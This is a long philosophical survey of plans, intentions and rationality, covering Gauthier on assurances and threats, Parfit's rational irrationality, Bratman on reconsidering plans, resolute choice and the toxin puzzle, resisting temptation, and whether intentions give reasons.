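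Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that risk is a general problem for theories that judge plans by whether people fare better by acting on them. She considers whether such theories could adopt what she calls the Chance Benefit Thesis, that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. The unlucky farmer could then say that the assurance did benefit him, by giving him an 80 per cent chance of 8. But the farmer whose threat failed could also say that he benefited, because he had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the lane in shared repair. If past chances count as benefits, they may justify carrying out failed threats too, so Gauthier could not easily use the thesis to defend assurances alone.

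Gauthier's own solution was to consider policies. If the farmer expects to exchange help in this way ten times, he can expect to be lucky eight times, for a total of 8 × 8 = 64. Without the policy he would get 10 × 5 = 50. When he honours an unlucky assurance, he can compare his position with what it would have been without the policy, and he is still ahead. Similarly, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular retaliation may lose money, even allowing for its effect on the firm's reputation, but it can be rational if the firm does better with the policy than without it.

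This makes some threats rational again, but not what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats, which would be so disastrous to carry out that no benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for it. Policies also don't help someone who needs to give a single risky assurance and has no others to offset the risk.

Gauthier conceded that, on this account, a rational person would be unable to make an apocalyptic threat even if it were the only thing that could save her from serious misfortune. He considered returning to his earlier theory, but under that theory she would persist in a course she could see was leading to disaster. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life will go best as judged from every point in time. This weakens his case against the objector. If rational people will sometimes do worse under any account, the standard view is not mistaken merely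 because they do worse under it. Gauthier could still claim that his account reduces the problem.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit accepted that rationality can be a disadvantage. He rejected the linking principle, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. On his view, the farmer should become trustworthy if he can, even though he will then act irrationally when he returns the help.

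Parfit's clearest example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts seems plainly irrational. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now does no good, but it still results from a useful disposition.

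Parfit finished the essay in 1994 and directed it at Gauthier's earlier writings, in which an act is rational if it results from an advantageous disposition. The example is very damaging to that view but less damaging to *Assure and Threaten*, because the man can take the drug without intending to burn anything. Keeping the manuscripts is therefore consistent with the intentions he had when he took it, and Gauthier's later test gives him no reason to burn them. The farmer's case is different because his assurance includes an intention to return the help.

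Parfit's main example is harder to answer. Two men are on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. The first keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the second his slave. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die, because it had been reasonable to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The second man no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut.

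Parfit responded by adding to the story. Suppose the man would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not learned to ignore threats. Acquiring this disposition made his life go better, even if it kills him today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Under Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for him to refuse and die. Parfit saw no reason why a past benefit should commit anyone to this.

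The example also seems to count against Gauthier's account of policies. If ignoring threats is the man's policy, he has lived longer with it than he would have without it, so under Gauthier's test he may only refuse. Gauthier could reply that people may reasonably change their minds when their situation differs significantly from what they expected, as it does once the rescuers arrive. But he put off explaining how his theory would assess such changes, so it is not clear that he was entitled to this reply.

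Parfit suggested that Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is making one's life go better. The man could then hand over the coconut, but the farmer could also renege. Being trustworthy helps the farmer while his neighbour is deciding whether to help, but by the second harvest it leaves him 6 worse off and brings him no benefit unless he is negotiating another agreement. If past benefits count, the man on the island may have to die rather than give up a coconut, and if they do not, the farmer has no reason to return the help. This is Parfit's strongest objection, because a rule that gave the right answer in both cases would need to explain why past benefits matter only in the farmer's.

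### Whether a useful view of rationality is true

Parfit also attacked the claim that people should accept Gauthier's view because they would do better if they did. He imagined a demon who rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie, wearing a pink bow tie, can act rationally. The belief would be useful but false. Gauthier had discussed such a demon and agreed that the rewarded beliefs would be false.

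Gauthier originally started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent, and inferred that people should replace that theory with his own. Shelly Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible, and that if the standard theory is false, its recommendations do not matter.

*Assure and Threaten* partly avoids these objections. There Gauthier argued that a way of deliberating is rational because it serves the agent's aim, and that nothing else makes an act rational. He did not argue that his view is true because believing it is useful. But Parfit could ask why the usefulness of a way of deliberating should make each resulting act rational. Levy argues that Gauthier never rules out rational irrationality.

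Gauthier had also argued, in an exchange with David Lewis about deterrence, that people who accept a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, insisted on judging the intention and the action separately, and refused to infer the rationality of either from that of the other. Parfit supported him by pointing out that the policy can succeed without the actions. The neighbour comes to the first harvest because the farmer intends to help her later. His helping at the second harvest is an unwelcome side effect of that intention.

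Parfit and Gauthier could still both advise the farmer, before the first harvest, to become someone who will return the help. Parfit accepted that this might be harder for people who think returning it is irrational, and that they might need hypnosis or drugs. A farmer who agrees with Gauthier may only have to decide to return the help. This is an advantage of holding Gauthier's view, but the demon example shows why it does not make the view true.

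### Changing one's intentions or one's desires

MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier's theory would keep the farmer to his word. Once the neighbour has helped, an intention to renege would serve the farmer better than his intention to return the help. If he chooses intentions by how well they serve him, he should switch. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses a similar objection that Mark Vorobej made to Gauthier's earlier defence of deterrence. A disposition to retaliate is best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate is best afterwards. Gauthier replied that the agent had already allowed for a possible attack when she chose her disposition, so she would be counting it twice if she changed her disposition after the attack. MacIntosh answered that the attack changes the situation, because deterrence is no longer possible.

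The objection is weaker against the 1994 test. At the second harvest, the farmer compares honouring his assurance with never having given one, and forming a new intention does not change either side of that comparison. He would have reason to switch only if he compared intentions by what they would bring him from then on, which Gauthier rejects. But MacIntosh is right that the farmer's desires have not changed. He still wants whatever the 6 would buy him, and he has no desire to help his neighbour.

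MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's theory has conflicting implications for threats. Suppose the farmer who wants to save the lane could take a pill that would make him determined to carry out his threat but lower his payoff by 1. With the pill, he can expect 6.3 − 1 = 5.3, compared with 4 if he makes no threat. Taking the pill is therefore rational, but it produces an intention that Gauthier considers irrational. MacIntosh concludes that the theory both requires and forbids taking it. This goes too far, since one can call an intention irrational without forbidding the act that causes it. But Gauthier would then have to say that it is rational for the farmer to make himself irrational, which is Parfit's position.

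MacIntosh's own solution is for people to change what they want. He argues that it is rational to replace a desire if doing so would serve the agent's present desires. The farmer should come to care more about keeping his assurance than about saving the 6. He can then intend to help, because helping will be what he most wants. This satisfies both the linking principle and the standard view, and it gets him the benefit of the assurance. The solution also works for threats. A leader who wants to minimise harm would come to want to minimise it except where it results from carrying out a deterrent threat.

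MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person's desires would change in this way without a pill, just as her beliefs change in response to evidence. The comparison is doubtful, because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while the farmer would acquire his new desire only because having it is useful. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice also applies, because a farmer who now wants to help no longer has the problem that Gauthier was trying to solve.

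Bratman uses self-governance to explain part of the force of the demands on planners, and he has used a related idea to adjust Gauthier's theory. Once an agent accepts a standard for deliberating, continuing to follow it can be part of governing her own life, so the standard can reinforce itself. Bratman proposed this adjustment partly in response to Kieran Setiya's worry about a "fragmentation of practical reason", in which different agents would be subject to different standards.

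The adjustment gives the farmer some reason to return his neighbour's help at the second harvest, even though he has already received it. If he has accepted a standard of honouring worthwhile assurances and cares about governing his own life over time, returning the help serves a concern he still has. The adjustment gives less reason to a farmer who never accepted the standard, or who cares only about how much money he takes to Florida.

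## When to keep a plan without reconsidering it

At the second harvest, Gauthier's farmer asks whether he should keep his word, but people carrying out ordinary plans rarely ask whether to continue. A theory of planning therefore has to explain both what a person should do once she reconsiders a plan and when she may reasonably carry it out without reconsidering. Bratman's 1992 paper is mainly about the second question.

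### What it costs to think again

Suppose a woman has rented a cottage by the sea for a week in June, booked kennels for the dog, and invited a friend to visit on the Wednesday. A few days before she leaves, the forecast changes from sunshine to showers. If she reconsiders where to go, she has to look for other cottages, check each one against the kennel booking and the friend's visit, and work out how to get there. She may also let her friend down. Suppose all this would leave her worse off by 3 units.

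Bratman distinguishes three situations she might be in, according to what would happen if she thought again:

- Nothing better is available. She would keep her plan, having spent 3 for no benefit.
- A cottage inland would be better by 2. She would change her plan, but she would end up worse off by 3 − 2 = 1.
- A cottage inland would be better by 10. She would change her plan and gain 10 − 3 = 7.

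He calls these "wouldn't-change", "would-change/not-worth-it" and "would-change/worth-it" cases. If nothing better is available, her reasons for going to the sea are enough to support the plan, and her earlier decision makes no difference. She may still pack a raincoat, since new information often changes the details of a plan without reopening it. Her earlier decision matters when the inland cottage is better by only 2. Like the man at the theatre, she may then reasonably keep a plan she would not choose afresh.

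She usually cannot tell which situation she is in without reconsidering. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she would find an option better by 10, and that otherwise she would find nothing better. Looking would gain her 0.20 × 10 = 2 on average but lose her 3, so she should keep her plan. Looking would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 30 per cent. One time in five she will miss a much better cottage, but it is still sensible not to look.

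### Judging habits instead of occasions

Working out whether to reconsider also takes time, and a person who did it at every change in the forecast would soon struggle to get anything done. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits that lead them to notice some changes and overlook others. He judges these habits by their expected long-run effect on how well a person satisfies her rational desires. A habit is reasonable if this effect is above some threshold, so it doesn't have to be the best possible.

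Suppose there are 100 occasions like the one with the cottage, and on 20 of them another option is better by 10. Someone who always reconsiders gains 20 × 10 = 200 but loses 100 × 3 = 300 by reconsidering, a net loss of 100. Someone who never reconsiders gains and loses nothing. Suppose a third person reconsiders only when storms are forecast, which happens on 25 occasions, including 15 of the 20 with a better option. Her net gain is 15 × 10 − 25 × 3 = 75.

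Her habit still makes her miss five good opportunities by keeping plans she would have done well to change. Bratman nevertheless counts her as reasonable, because she is relying on a good habit. His theory, like Gauthier's, has two tiers. He judges the habit by its results, and each failure to reconsider by whether it comes from a reasonable habit.

Habits of reconsideration also affect other people. If a man is known to drop lunch appointments whenever something slightly better turns up, his friends will be less willing to arrange lunch with him. This habit would hurt him even if reconsidering took no time. Similarly, someone starting a long project such as a book needs to know, like the student on the two-year course, that she doesn't treat every setback as an excuse to think again.

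### Smart's problem

Two-tier theories face an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made against rule utilitarianism, the view that rules should be judged by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the rules. Suppose the rule of keeping promises has good consequences, but breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would have better consequences than keeping it. A rule utilitarian says that breaking it is wrong. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", because someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to ignore the consequences in this case.

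The holidaymaker could be in a similar position. Her friend cancels, the kennels offer a refund, and her sister offers her a much better cottage for the same week. It is now obvious to her that changing the plan is worth the trouble. If she has a generally excellent habit of ignoring late offers, must she still drive to the sea as planned?

Bratman holds that a person must reconsider her plan in two kinds of case, whatever her habits are. The first is when she learns that she cannot carry it out. The second is when it is obvious to her that changing it would be worth the trouble, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement. Her habits determine whether she should reconsider only in other cases. Bratman thinks good habits usually include an exception for obvious cases, but he doesn't rely on this because habits without the exception might sometimes have better results.

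He locates this position among six views of why it can be reasonable to keep a plan after circumstances have changed:

| View | What can make it reasonable to keep the plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Interim report | The reasons for the planned act still favour it |
| 2. Interim report plus costs | As in 1, or reconsidering would cost more than it gained |
| 3. Restricted two-tier theory | A reasonable habit leaves the plan alone, and it is not obvious that changing would be worth it; habits are judged by how well they limit reconsideration to worthwhile cases |
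| 4. The same, with coordination | As in 3, but habits are also judged by how far they help people coordinate |
| 5. Unrestricted two-tier theory | As in 4, but the habit decides even when changing would obviously be better |
| 6. Intrinsic stability | Something in the nature of intention itself |

Bratman finds the first view in Davidson's comparison of an intention to an interim report. He tentatively assigns the last to Michael Robins, who identified intentions with a kind of normative commitment, and suspects that it lets people create reasons merely by intending things. Bratman's own view is the fourth, which differs from the second on the five missed opportunities. Reconsidering would have been worthwhile on those occasions, so the second view doesn't support keeping the plan, but Bratman can still appeal to the habit to support it.

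### McClennen's challenge

McClennen thought that anyone who gives this much weight to coordination should also accept resolute choice. In his 1990 book he altered the toxin puzzle so that the billionaire's machine also checks whether the woman would later reconsider and abandon her intention, and she gets the million only if she would go through with it. McClennen described this as a coordination problem between the woman at midnight, who wants the plan carried out, and the woman the next afternoon, who would rather not be ill. A policy of not reconsidering would solve it and make her 999,000 dollars better off. If Bratman judges habits by what they contribute to coordination, he should apparently approve of this one.

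Bratman accepts that coordination has benefits beyond saving time on decisions. But in the afternoon it is obvious to the woman that she would do better to pour the toxin away, so his restriction requires her to reconsider. Since no promise to anyone else is at stake, she should then think about what will happen from that point on. He adds that ordinary plans remain quite stable despite this exception, because it is seldom obvious to someone halfway through a book, or on the way to lunch with a friend, that she should abandon the plan.

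McClennen recommended a resolute policy only where a person can expect to benefit from it both when she plans and when she acts. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* likewise describes his theory as requiring a plan to be defensible from both points of view. The woman's policy meets this condition, since even in the afternoon she is far richer than she would have been without it. McClennen later denied that his argument depended on the unrestricted theory.

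The dispute shows that Bratman's restriction does not follow from the value of good habits. An exception for obvious cases does the holidaymaker no harm and sometimes gets her a better cottage, but being someone who makes the exception costs the woman in the toxin case a million dollars. Bratman saw this, so he declined to defend the exception by its results. He based it on a separate claim, that a reflective person cannot rationally act against what she plainly sees to be better just because her habit is a good one. He thought a person deciding how to act could not ignore this claim, though someone designing a machine could.

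McClennen also wrote of a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that each side of a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does, and the woman at midnight is no longer around in the afternoon. Johanna Thoma adds in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* that if the two selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field without asking. If they are one agent, she has changed her mind, and nobody owes it to her to honour terms she no longer wants. These objections are a good reason to give up the talk of bargains, but McClennen's argument from the benefits of a policy does not depend on such talk.

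### Ann's second beer

Ann plans to stop at one beer so that she can read after dinner, but once she has drunk the first she will prefer a second. The following numbers fit what Bratman says about her:

| | Before dinner | After the first beer | At bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beer and her book | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Two beers and no book | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| No beer and her book | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Bratman adds, in the passage quoted in *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023), that the new preference is brief and does not feel compulsive. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that in such a case a person's desires seem to change in response to something she has done, not just because time has passed. Ann causes the change by drinking the beer she was right to order.

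Bratman's 1992 account was about changes of belief, and Ann learns nothing new at the table. If she doesn't reconsider her plan, she reads her book. But if she asks herself whether to have another beer, the answer seems obvious, since she now values an evening with another beer at 9 and an evening with her book at 7. If the rule about obvious cases also covered changes of preference, Ann should order the beer for the same reason that the woman should pour away the toxin. Ann could avoid this conclusion by distrusting her own judgement, but one beer may not have impaired it. Most people think that Ann should keep to her plan and that the woman should not drink the toxin, so the two cases must differ in some other way.

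### The no-regret condition

Bratman's proposal, in his 1998 essay on toxin and temptation, was to look at how the agent will see her choice afterwards. Hinchman sets out the contrast, which comes to this:

| | If she keeps to the plan | If she abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | She will not regret it | She will regret it |
| The woman with the toxin | She will regret it | She will not regret it |

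The relevant time is what Bratman called "plan's end", the point after which the person's attitude to the act will not change. A person can reasonably stick to a plan she would now prefer to drop if she expects that, at plan's end, she would be glad to have kept it and sorry to have dropped it. Ann meets this condition but the woman does not.

Bratman's condition matches most people's reactions, but it is less independent of the dispute with McClennen than it seems. If the woman drinks, she will have spent a day in pain, but she will be 999,000 dollars better off than if she had never formed the intention. She will regret drinking only if she looks back at the afternoon's choice by itself and thinks that she could have kept the money and avoided the pain. A convinced resolute chooser would look back at the whole course of action and be content with it. The condition therefore separates the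 cases for people who already judge the afternoon's choice by itself, but it gives a resolute chooser no reason to judge it that way.

Hinchman accepts the general approach but thinks Bratman describes the regret wrongly. Any act may have unforeseen consequences, so a person can't be required to expect no regret of any kind. Hinchman separates regret from disappointment. The woman who drinks would not be disappointed by the result, since she is rich, but she would still "feel like an idiot" for having followed an intention when there was no longer any point. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), Hinchman calls this "trust-regret", because the agent regrets having trusted her earlier intention.

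He also gives a counterexample to the idea of plan's end. A man is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. He plans to first spend a week showing them how much he loves them. He expects to regret that week soon afterwards and for the rest of his life. He can still form the plan and carry it out, and the regret he foresees seems irrelevant to whether he should.

Bratman could answer that regret should count only if it comes from a point of view that shares the planner's basic values. This deals with the cult, but it makes the condition harder to apply. It requires an explanation of why Ann's preference at the table is a passing lapse while her preference at bedtime expresses her values, and the explanation can't just be that the bedtime preference comes last. Hinchman proposes instead that a person who forms an intention is, in effect, telling a story about herself to a later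 self who can appreciate it. The man's story makes sense to someone who still loves his parents, whether or not he will ever be that person again. On this account, plan's end is a point of view that the plan itself supplies, and the planner may never occupy it.

### Governing oneself over time

It is still unclear why Ann should care, as she looks at the menu, what she will think at bedtime. Hinchman notes that Bratman came to base the condition on an account of when an agent's choices have authority for her. The 2017 essay develops this account into a theory of self-governance over time.

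A person governs herself at a particular moment when her standpoint is coherent enough to determine where she stands on the matter, and her choice follows from that. To govern herself over a longer period, she must do this at each stage, and the stages must be connected as the parts of a plan are. Odysseus tied to the mast manages himself successfully, but he doesn't govern himself in this sense, because the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

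The connections resemble those between people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts the details to fit what the other is doing. Likewise, a candidate who decides in the morning how to answer a question at an evening interview expects to act through the intention she will have then. In the evening, she fills in the details to fit what she worked out earlier. Bratman admits that the comparison is only partial, since what she does in the evening cannot influence what she did in the morning. Several generations building a cathedral are a closer match, because the later builders cannot influence the earlier ones either.

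Temptation now seems to prevent a person from governing himself whichever way he acts. In Bratman's example, someone resolves in the morning to have only one glass at a party, but once there he will think it better to drink more. If he keeps to one glass, he acts against his own evaluation at the time, which looks like a failure to govern himself. If he drinks more, he abandons his plan, so he does not govern himself over time. Yet willpower seems to be a central example of governing oneself.

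Bratman responds by supposing that such a person also cares, for its own sake, about governing his life over time. This concern can change his standpoint at the party. With Ann's numbers, the second beer beats reading her book by 9 to 7 at the table. If her concern for governing herself over time adds 3 to keeping her plan, reading wins by 10 to 9, and she resists the beer without acting against her own standpoint. If it adds only 1, the beer still wins. Bratman accepts this result because he claims only that willpower and self-governance can sometimes go together.

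Bratman considers other concerns that might also support keeping a plan. Howard Sobel suggested that an agent may put a premium on steadfastness, and Wlodek Rabinowicz that her earlier choice of a plan may influence what she prefers. Bratman thinks these amount to a liking for mental tidiness. Thomas Kelly defended a wish to redeem one's past efforts by making sure they were not in vain. That wish could support keeping a plan for someone who has already given up a lot for it, but Ann has only made a decision before dinner. Bratman argues that self-governance is both more general than these concerns and plausibly worth wanting.

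The same concern also supports keeping a plan when there is no temptation to abandon it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he thinks that neither choice is better and that they are not equal either. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to leave. Each decision fits something he values, so he governs himself on both occasions. But by switching he gives up a continuity he could have had without compromising his values, so he governs his life over time less fully.

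If a concern for self-governance can outweigh the appeal of a beer, a strong enough concern might outweigh a day's illness and make it reasonable to drink the toxin. Bratman does not want the answer to depend on the concern's strength, so he brings back the no-regret condition. The time a plan covers often includes looking back on how it went. When Ann resists the beer, her choice fits her attitudes both before dinner and at bedtime. If the woman drank the toxin, she would be following her midnight plan but would later regret it. Drinking is therefore not a way of governing herself over time, so a concern for self-governance doesn't support it.

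This account explains why later regret matters, which the 1998 condition did not explain. It still assumes that the woman would regret drinking, so it gives McClennen no new reason to agree. It also makes the case for resisting temptation depend on what a person cares about, which implies that someone with no interest in governing her life over time has no reason of this kind to refuse the second beer.

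### Resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton thinks that the way to keep a plan under temptation is mostly to avoid reconsidering it. He describes a resolution as a special kind of intention, meant partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Weakness of will, in his view, is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of those desires. A man who thinks he should give up meat, and cheerfully admits that he never will, is inconsistent but not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he kept vowing to give it up and then gave in the next time he was tempted. Keeping a resolution can also be mere stubbornness, as when someone resolves to go without water for two days to see what it is like and persists when the thirst becomes overwhelming.

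Holton distinguishes three things a person may do with a resolution. She revises it if she changes it. She reconsiders it if she suspends it while she decides whether to change it. She rehearses it if she merely reminds herself of it and perhaps of her reasons. When the waiter comes round, Ann can rehearse her resolution by telling herself that she is having one beer tonight. If she starts comparing the beer with the book, she has suspended it, and a suspended resolution is hard to restore under temptation.

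Holton draws some of his evidence from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies did far worse, and those who were best at waiting sang, covered their eyes or even fell asleep. Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies made the children reconsider. He also cites experiments in which people who had resisted chocolate gave up sooner on a set of puzzles, as though they had tired a muscle. He warned that this research was recent and open to other interpretations, and that the chocolate experiments were not evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration. His argument about what is reasonable does not depend on the experiments.

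That argument concerns a healthy smoker who wants to give up soon. No single cigarette will do her much harm, so if she has resolved to stop next week, it is reasonable to smoke today. But if she has resolved to stop today, smoking today seems unreasonable. The resolution alone appears to have given her a reason to stop today. Holton replies that it gives her a strong reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason to decide in favour of stopping today if she does reconsider. He compares her with people whose god punishes them whenever they do long division correctly. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

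Holton applies this to the toxin puzzle. If the woman reconsiders in the afternoon, she should decide not to drink. It is less clear whether she should reconsider. She already has the money, so carrying out the plan is now pointless, but her resolution was meant to defeat the wish to avoid the illness. Because a single offer gives her no chance to acquire the habit of not reconsidering, Holton imagines a world where people can get the necessities of life only by intending to undergo pointless suffering later. Parents there would raise their children not to reconsider such intentions, and he thinks the children would be rational to follow their upbringing.

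Hinchman objects that making the offers common changes nothing. On each occasion a person could notice that she had been paid, stop, and avoid the suffering without losing anything, and she would feel foolish afterwards for not stopping. This objection works against anyone who does notice. Holton's children are safe only as long as the question of reconsidering never comes up, and he says himself that it is too late once a person is deciding whether to reconsider. His defence of willpower is therefore stronger where a moment's inattention is enough, as with Ann and the waiter, than where the pointlessness of the act is hard to overlook.

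Bratman also thinks that Holton's account leaves out too many temptations, but his reason is that people often reconsider and still resist. Alida Liberman doubts that the account works even for people who try not to reconsider. In a later book, Holton described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to be deflected from it. As Bruxvoort reports, Liberman argues that whatever tempts a person to watch another episode also tempts her to reconsider her decision to turn off the television, so the second intention is as vulnerable as the first. Liberman would replace it with a desire not to reconsider, supported by the wish to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort answers that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. She adds that an effective person does not keep every resolution, since a runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to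 injure herself. In her view, the most rational course is to develop a character that the temptation does not appeal to.

Holton has a partial reply to Liberman. An instruction not to think of a certain number is almost impossible to obey, but an instruction not to trace the route from home to work, street by street, is easy. Reconsidering a resolution is more like tracing the route, because it takes several steps. The further intention doesn't have to outweigh the temptation if it can keep the person from starting to reconsider. Whether it can is a question of psychology, and probably varies with the person and the temptation. Bruxvoort's advice is good but takes years to follow, so it won't help Ann this evening.

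### What Ann's choice is measured by

Thoma thinks that much of the puzzle comes from measuring instrumental rationality by the agent's preferences at the time of action. By that measure, Ann should have the second beer, and resisting is not her best strategy at the table, just as it was not the television viewer's after one episode. Gauthier once replied that a tempted person still wants to resist similar temptations in future. Ann might well want to stop at one beer every night from tomorrow on, but the policy she likes best at the table is to stop at one every night except tonight.

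The alternative is to judge Ann's choice by her underlying desires and concerns, which her preferences may represent badly. If those desires and concerns change during dinner, the same difficulty returns. If they favour the book throughout, the second beer is a mistake, because refusing it is the best way for Ann to get what she cares about. No theory of plans is needed to explain why she should refuse. Thoma favours this view, and suggests that a change of preference that soon reverses may be a sign that someone is briefly confused about what she wants.

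The brevity of a preference is not a reliable sign that it misrepresents what a person cares about. Thoma mentions Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may be brief and still express what she cares about better than her earlier resolution did. The no-regret condition calls for similar caution, because people can later regret a choice that was right at the time.

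Thoma allows one exception to her claim that arguments for resisting temptation are either unsuccessful or unnecessary. Ann's underlying concerns might leave it open whether the book or the second beer matters more, so that both rankings in the table express them equally well. If she then lets her ranking change during dinner, and predicts that she will, she orders no beer, just as the sophisticated viewer watched nothing. Sticking to one ranking all evening saves her from this result, which is worse on either ranking than having one beer and reading her book. Thoma thinks that only some real temptations are like this.

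Bratman's later theory can be put in the same terms. Throughout dinner, Ann may care about governing her own life over time. If she does, and the concern is strong enough, refusing the beer serves her stable concerns. Her decision before dinner then matters in its own right, because she cares partly about carrying out her plans. If she has no such concern, she may still have good reason to stop at one beer, but the reason is the book, and it would be just as good if she had never made a plan.

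## Whether having a plan is a reason to follow it

If Ann's reason for stopping at one beer is her book, her plan to stop gives her no further reason. Yet people who have decided something usually take the next step as if the decision itself were a reason to act. Either a plan gives the planner a new reason to act, or something else makes it reasonable to carry the plan out.

### The bootstrapping objection

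In Cullity (2008), *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, a doctor convinces a patient that a drug will cure him, when it will actually kill him. Cullity uses "reason" for a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone knows it, so the patient has no reason to take the drug. He falsely believes he has one and decides to take the drug. If a decision to act were itself a reason to act, his decision would make his false belief true.

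Even if this new reason is trivial compared with the patient's death, it could outweigh a smaller harm. Suppose a decision gives a reason of strength 5 to carry it out, and the drug only causes a rash, which is a reason of strength 3 against taking it. Before deciding, the patient ought not to take the drug, but once he decides to take it, he ought to, only because he made the wrong decision. Bratman called this problem bootstrapping when he discussed the politician's prepared attack.

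Cullity explains why the result is hard to accept. The decision to take the drug is a response to the same reasons that there are for taking it. If that response is mistaken, it can hardly be a further reason that corrects the mistake. Even if it is correct, treating it as a further reason would count the same considerations twice.

Two more of Cullity's cases help test the possible answers. In one, a traveller finds Melbourne and Tasmania equally good places for a holiday and picks Tasmania. In the other, a man rightly believes that he should skip Sunday's concert to prepare for a meeting he is chairing on Monday. He decides to go anyway, but is too lazy to buy a ticket before the concert sells out. He seems irrational both in deciding to go and in failing to buy a ticket. But if his decision gave him no reason to buy one, it is hard to say what was wrong with not doing so.

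### Intentions as reasons

Mintoff considers four explanations of how intending to mow a lawn could make mowing it rational. The intention might just be a strong desire to mow. It might leave the person unable to do or choose anything else. It might change her preferences, for example by giving her evidence that her present desires and beliefs favour mowing. Or it might be a reason in its own right, independent of any desire. Mintoff argues against the first three and concludes that the last, which he calls the Commitment account, deserves a closer look. This argument doesn't work against someone who denies that intentions make acts rational. Sobel, who invented the pencil offer, thought that making an act rational by intending it would be a kind of magic.

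The Commitment account easily explains why the traveller should go to Tasmania, since his intention breaks the tie. But it also implies that he would be wrong to switch to Melbourne, even if switching had no downside. And if every intention is a reason, the man has a reason to go to the concert just because he wrongly decided to.

Mintoff allows that perhaps only some intentions are reasons, and gives Gauthier's theory as an example. Under Gauthier's test, a commitment binds an agent only if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had made none. The man would have been better off if he had never decided on the concert, so his decision does not bind him. This avoids bootstrapping in his case, but only by making the force of a decision depend on the benefits of having made it.

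Cullity denies that decisions are generally reasons, but thinks they can affect what a person has reason to do. For example, a shopper in a supermarket queue notices that his toothpaste costs five cents more than a better brand. It is no longer worth going back to swap it, but his reason for keeping it is the trouble of swapping, not his decision to buy it.

Before he decides, the traveller has sufficient reason to go to either Tasmania or Melbourne, and a decisive reason not to go to both. Once he is going to Tasmania, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, so if a friend offers him a spare map of either place, he should take the one of Tasmania. This argument assumes that he will keep to his decision, so it doesn't explain why he should not change his mind.

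Cullity makes one exception, for a group that has to act together and uses a fair procedure to decide how. If villagers vote to build a playground on the worse of two sites, fairness may give them a reason to build it there. But that reason depends on the fairness of the vote as well as its result. Cullity concludes that having decided to do something can never be a person's whole reason for doing it.

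If intentions are reasons in their own right, the linking principle can be a basic norm, because having a rational plan helps make it rational to carry out. But in the toxin case, the intention would have to outweigh 1,000 dollars' worth of illness for drinking to be rational. The principle would also be less useful for rejecting bad plans. Suppose the woman who lends money to her brother would lose 100 dollars by suing him. If her intention to sue counted for more than that, suing would become reasonable once she planned it, and the principle could not rule out the plan.

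### Coherence without new reasons

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees that nobody can create a reason just by adopting an end. He explains the importance of intentions by a requirement on how attitudes fit together. Let *E* stand for intending an end, *M* for intending a means, and *B* for believing both that the end depends on the means and that one will take the means only if one now intends to. One could state the requirement in two ways:

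- Narrow scope: if *E* and *B*, then rationality requires *M*.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if *E* and *B*, then *M*).

*B* includes the belief about intending because people need not intend what will happen anyway. Broome imagines the Queen planning to catch a ten o'clock plane, which requires her to be awake at six. If she is already getting up at five to feed the corgis, she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

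Broome accepts the wide-scope version. The man in the concert example violates this requirement if he intends to go, believes he must now intend to buy a ticket, and does not intend to buy one. He could satisfy it either by intending to buy a ticket or by giving up the concert, and he should give up the concert. The requirement therefore explains his second fault without giving him a reason to buy a ticket.

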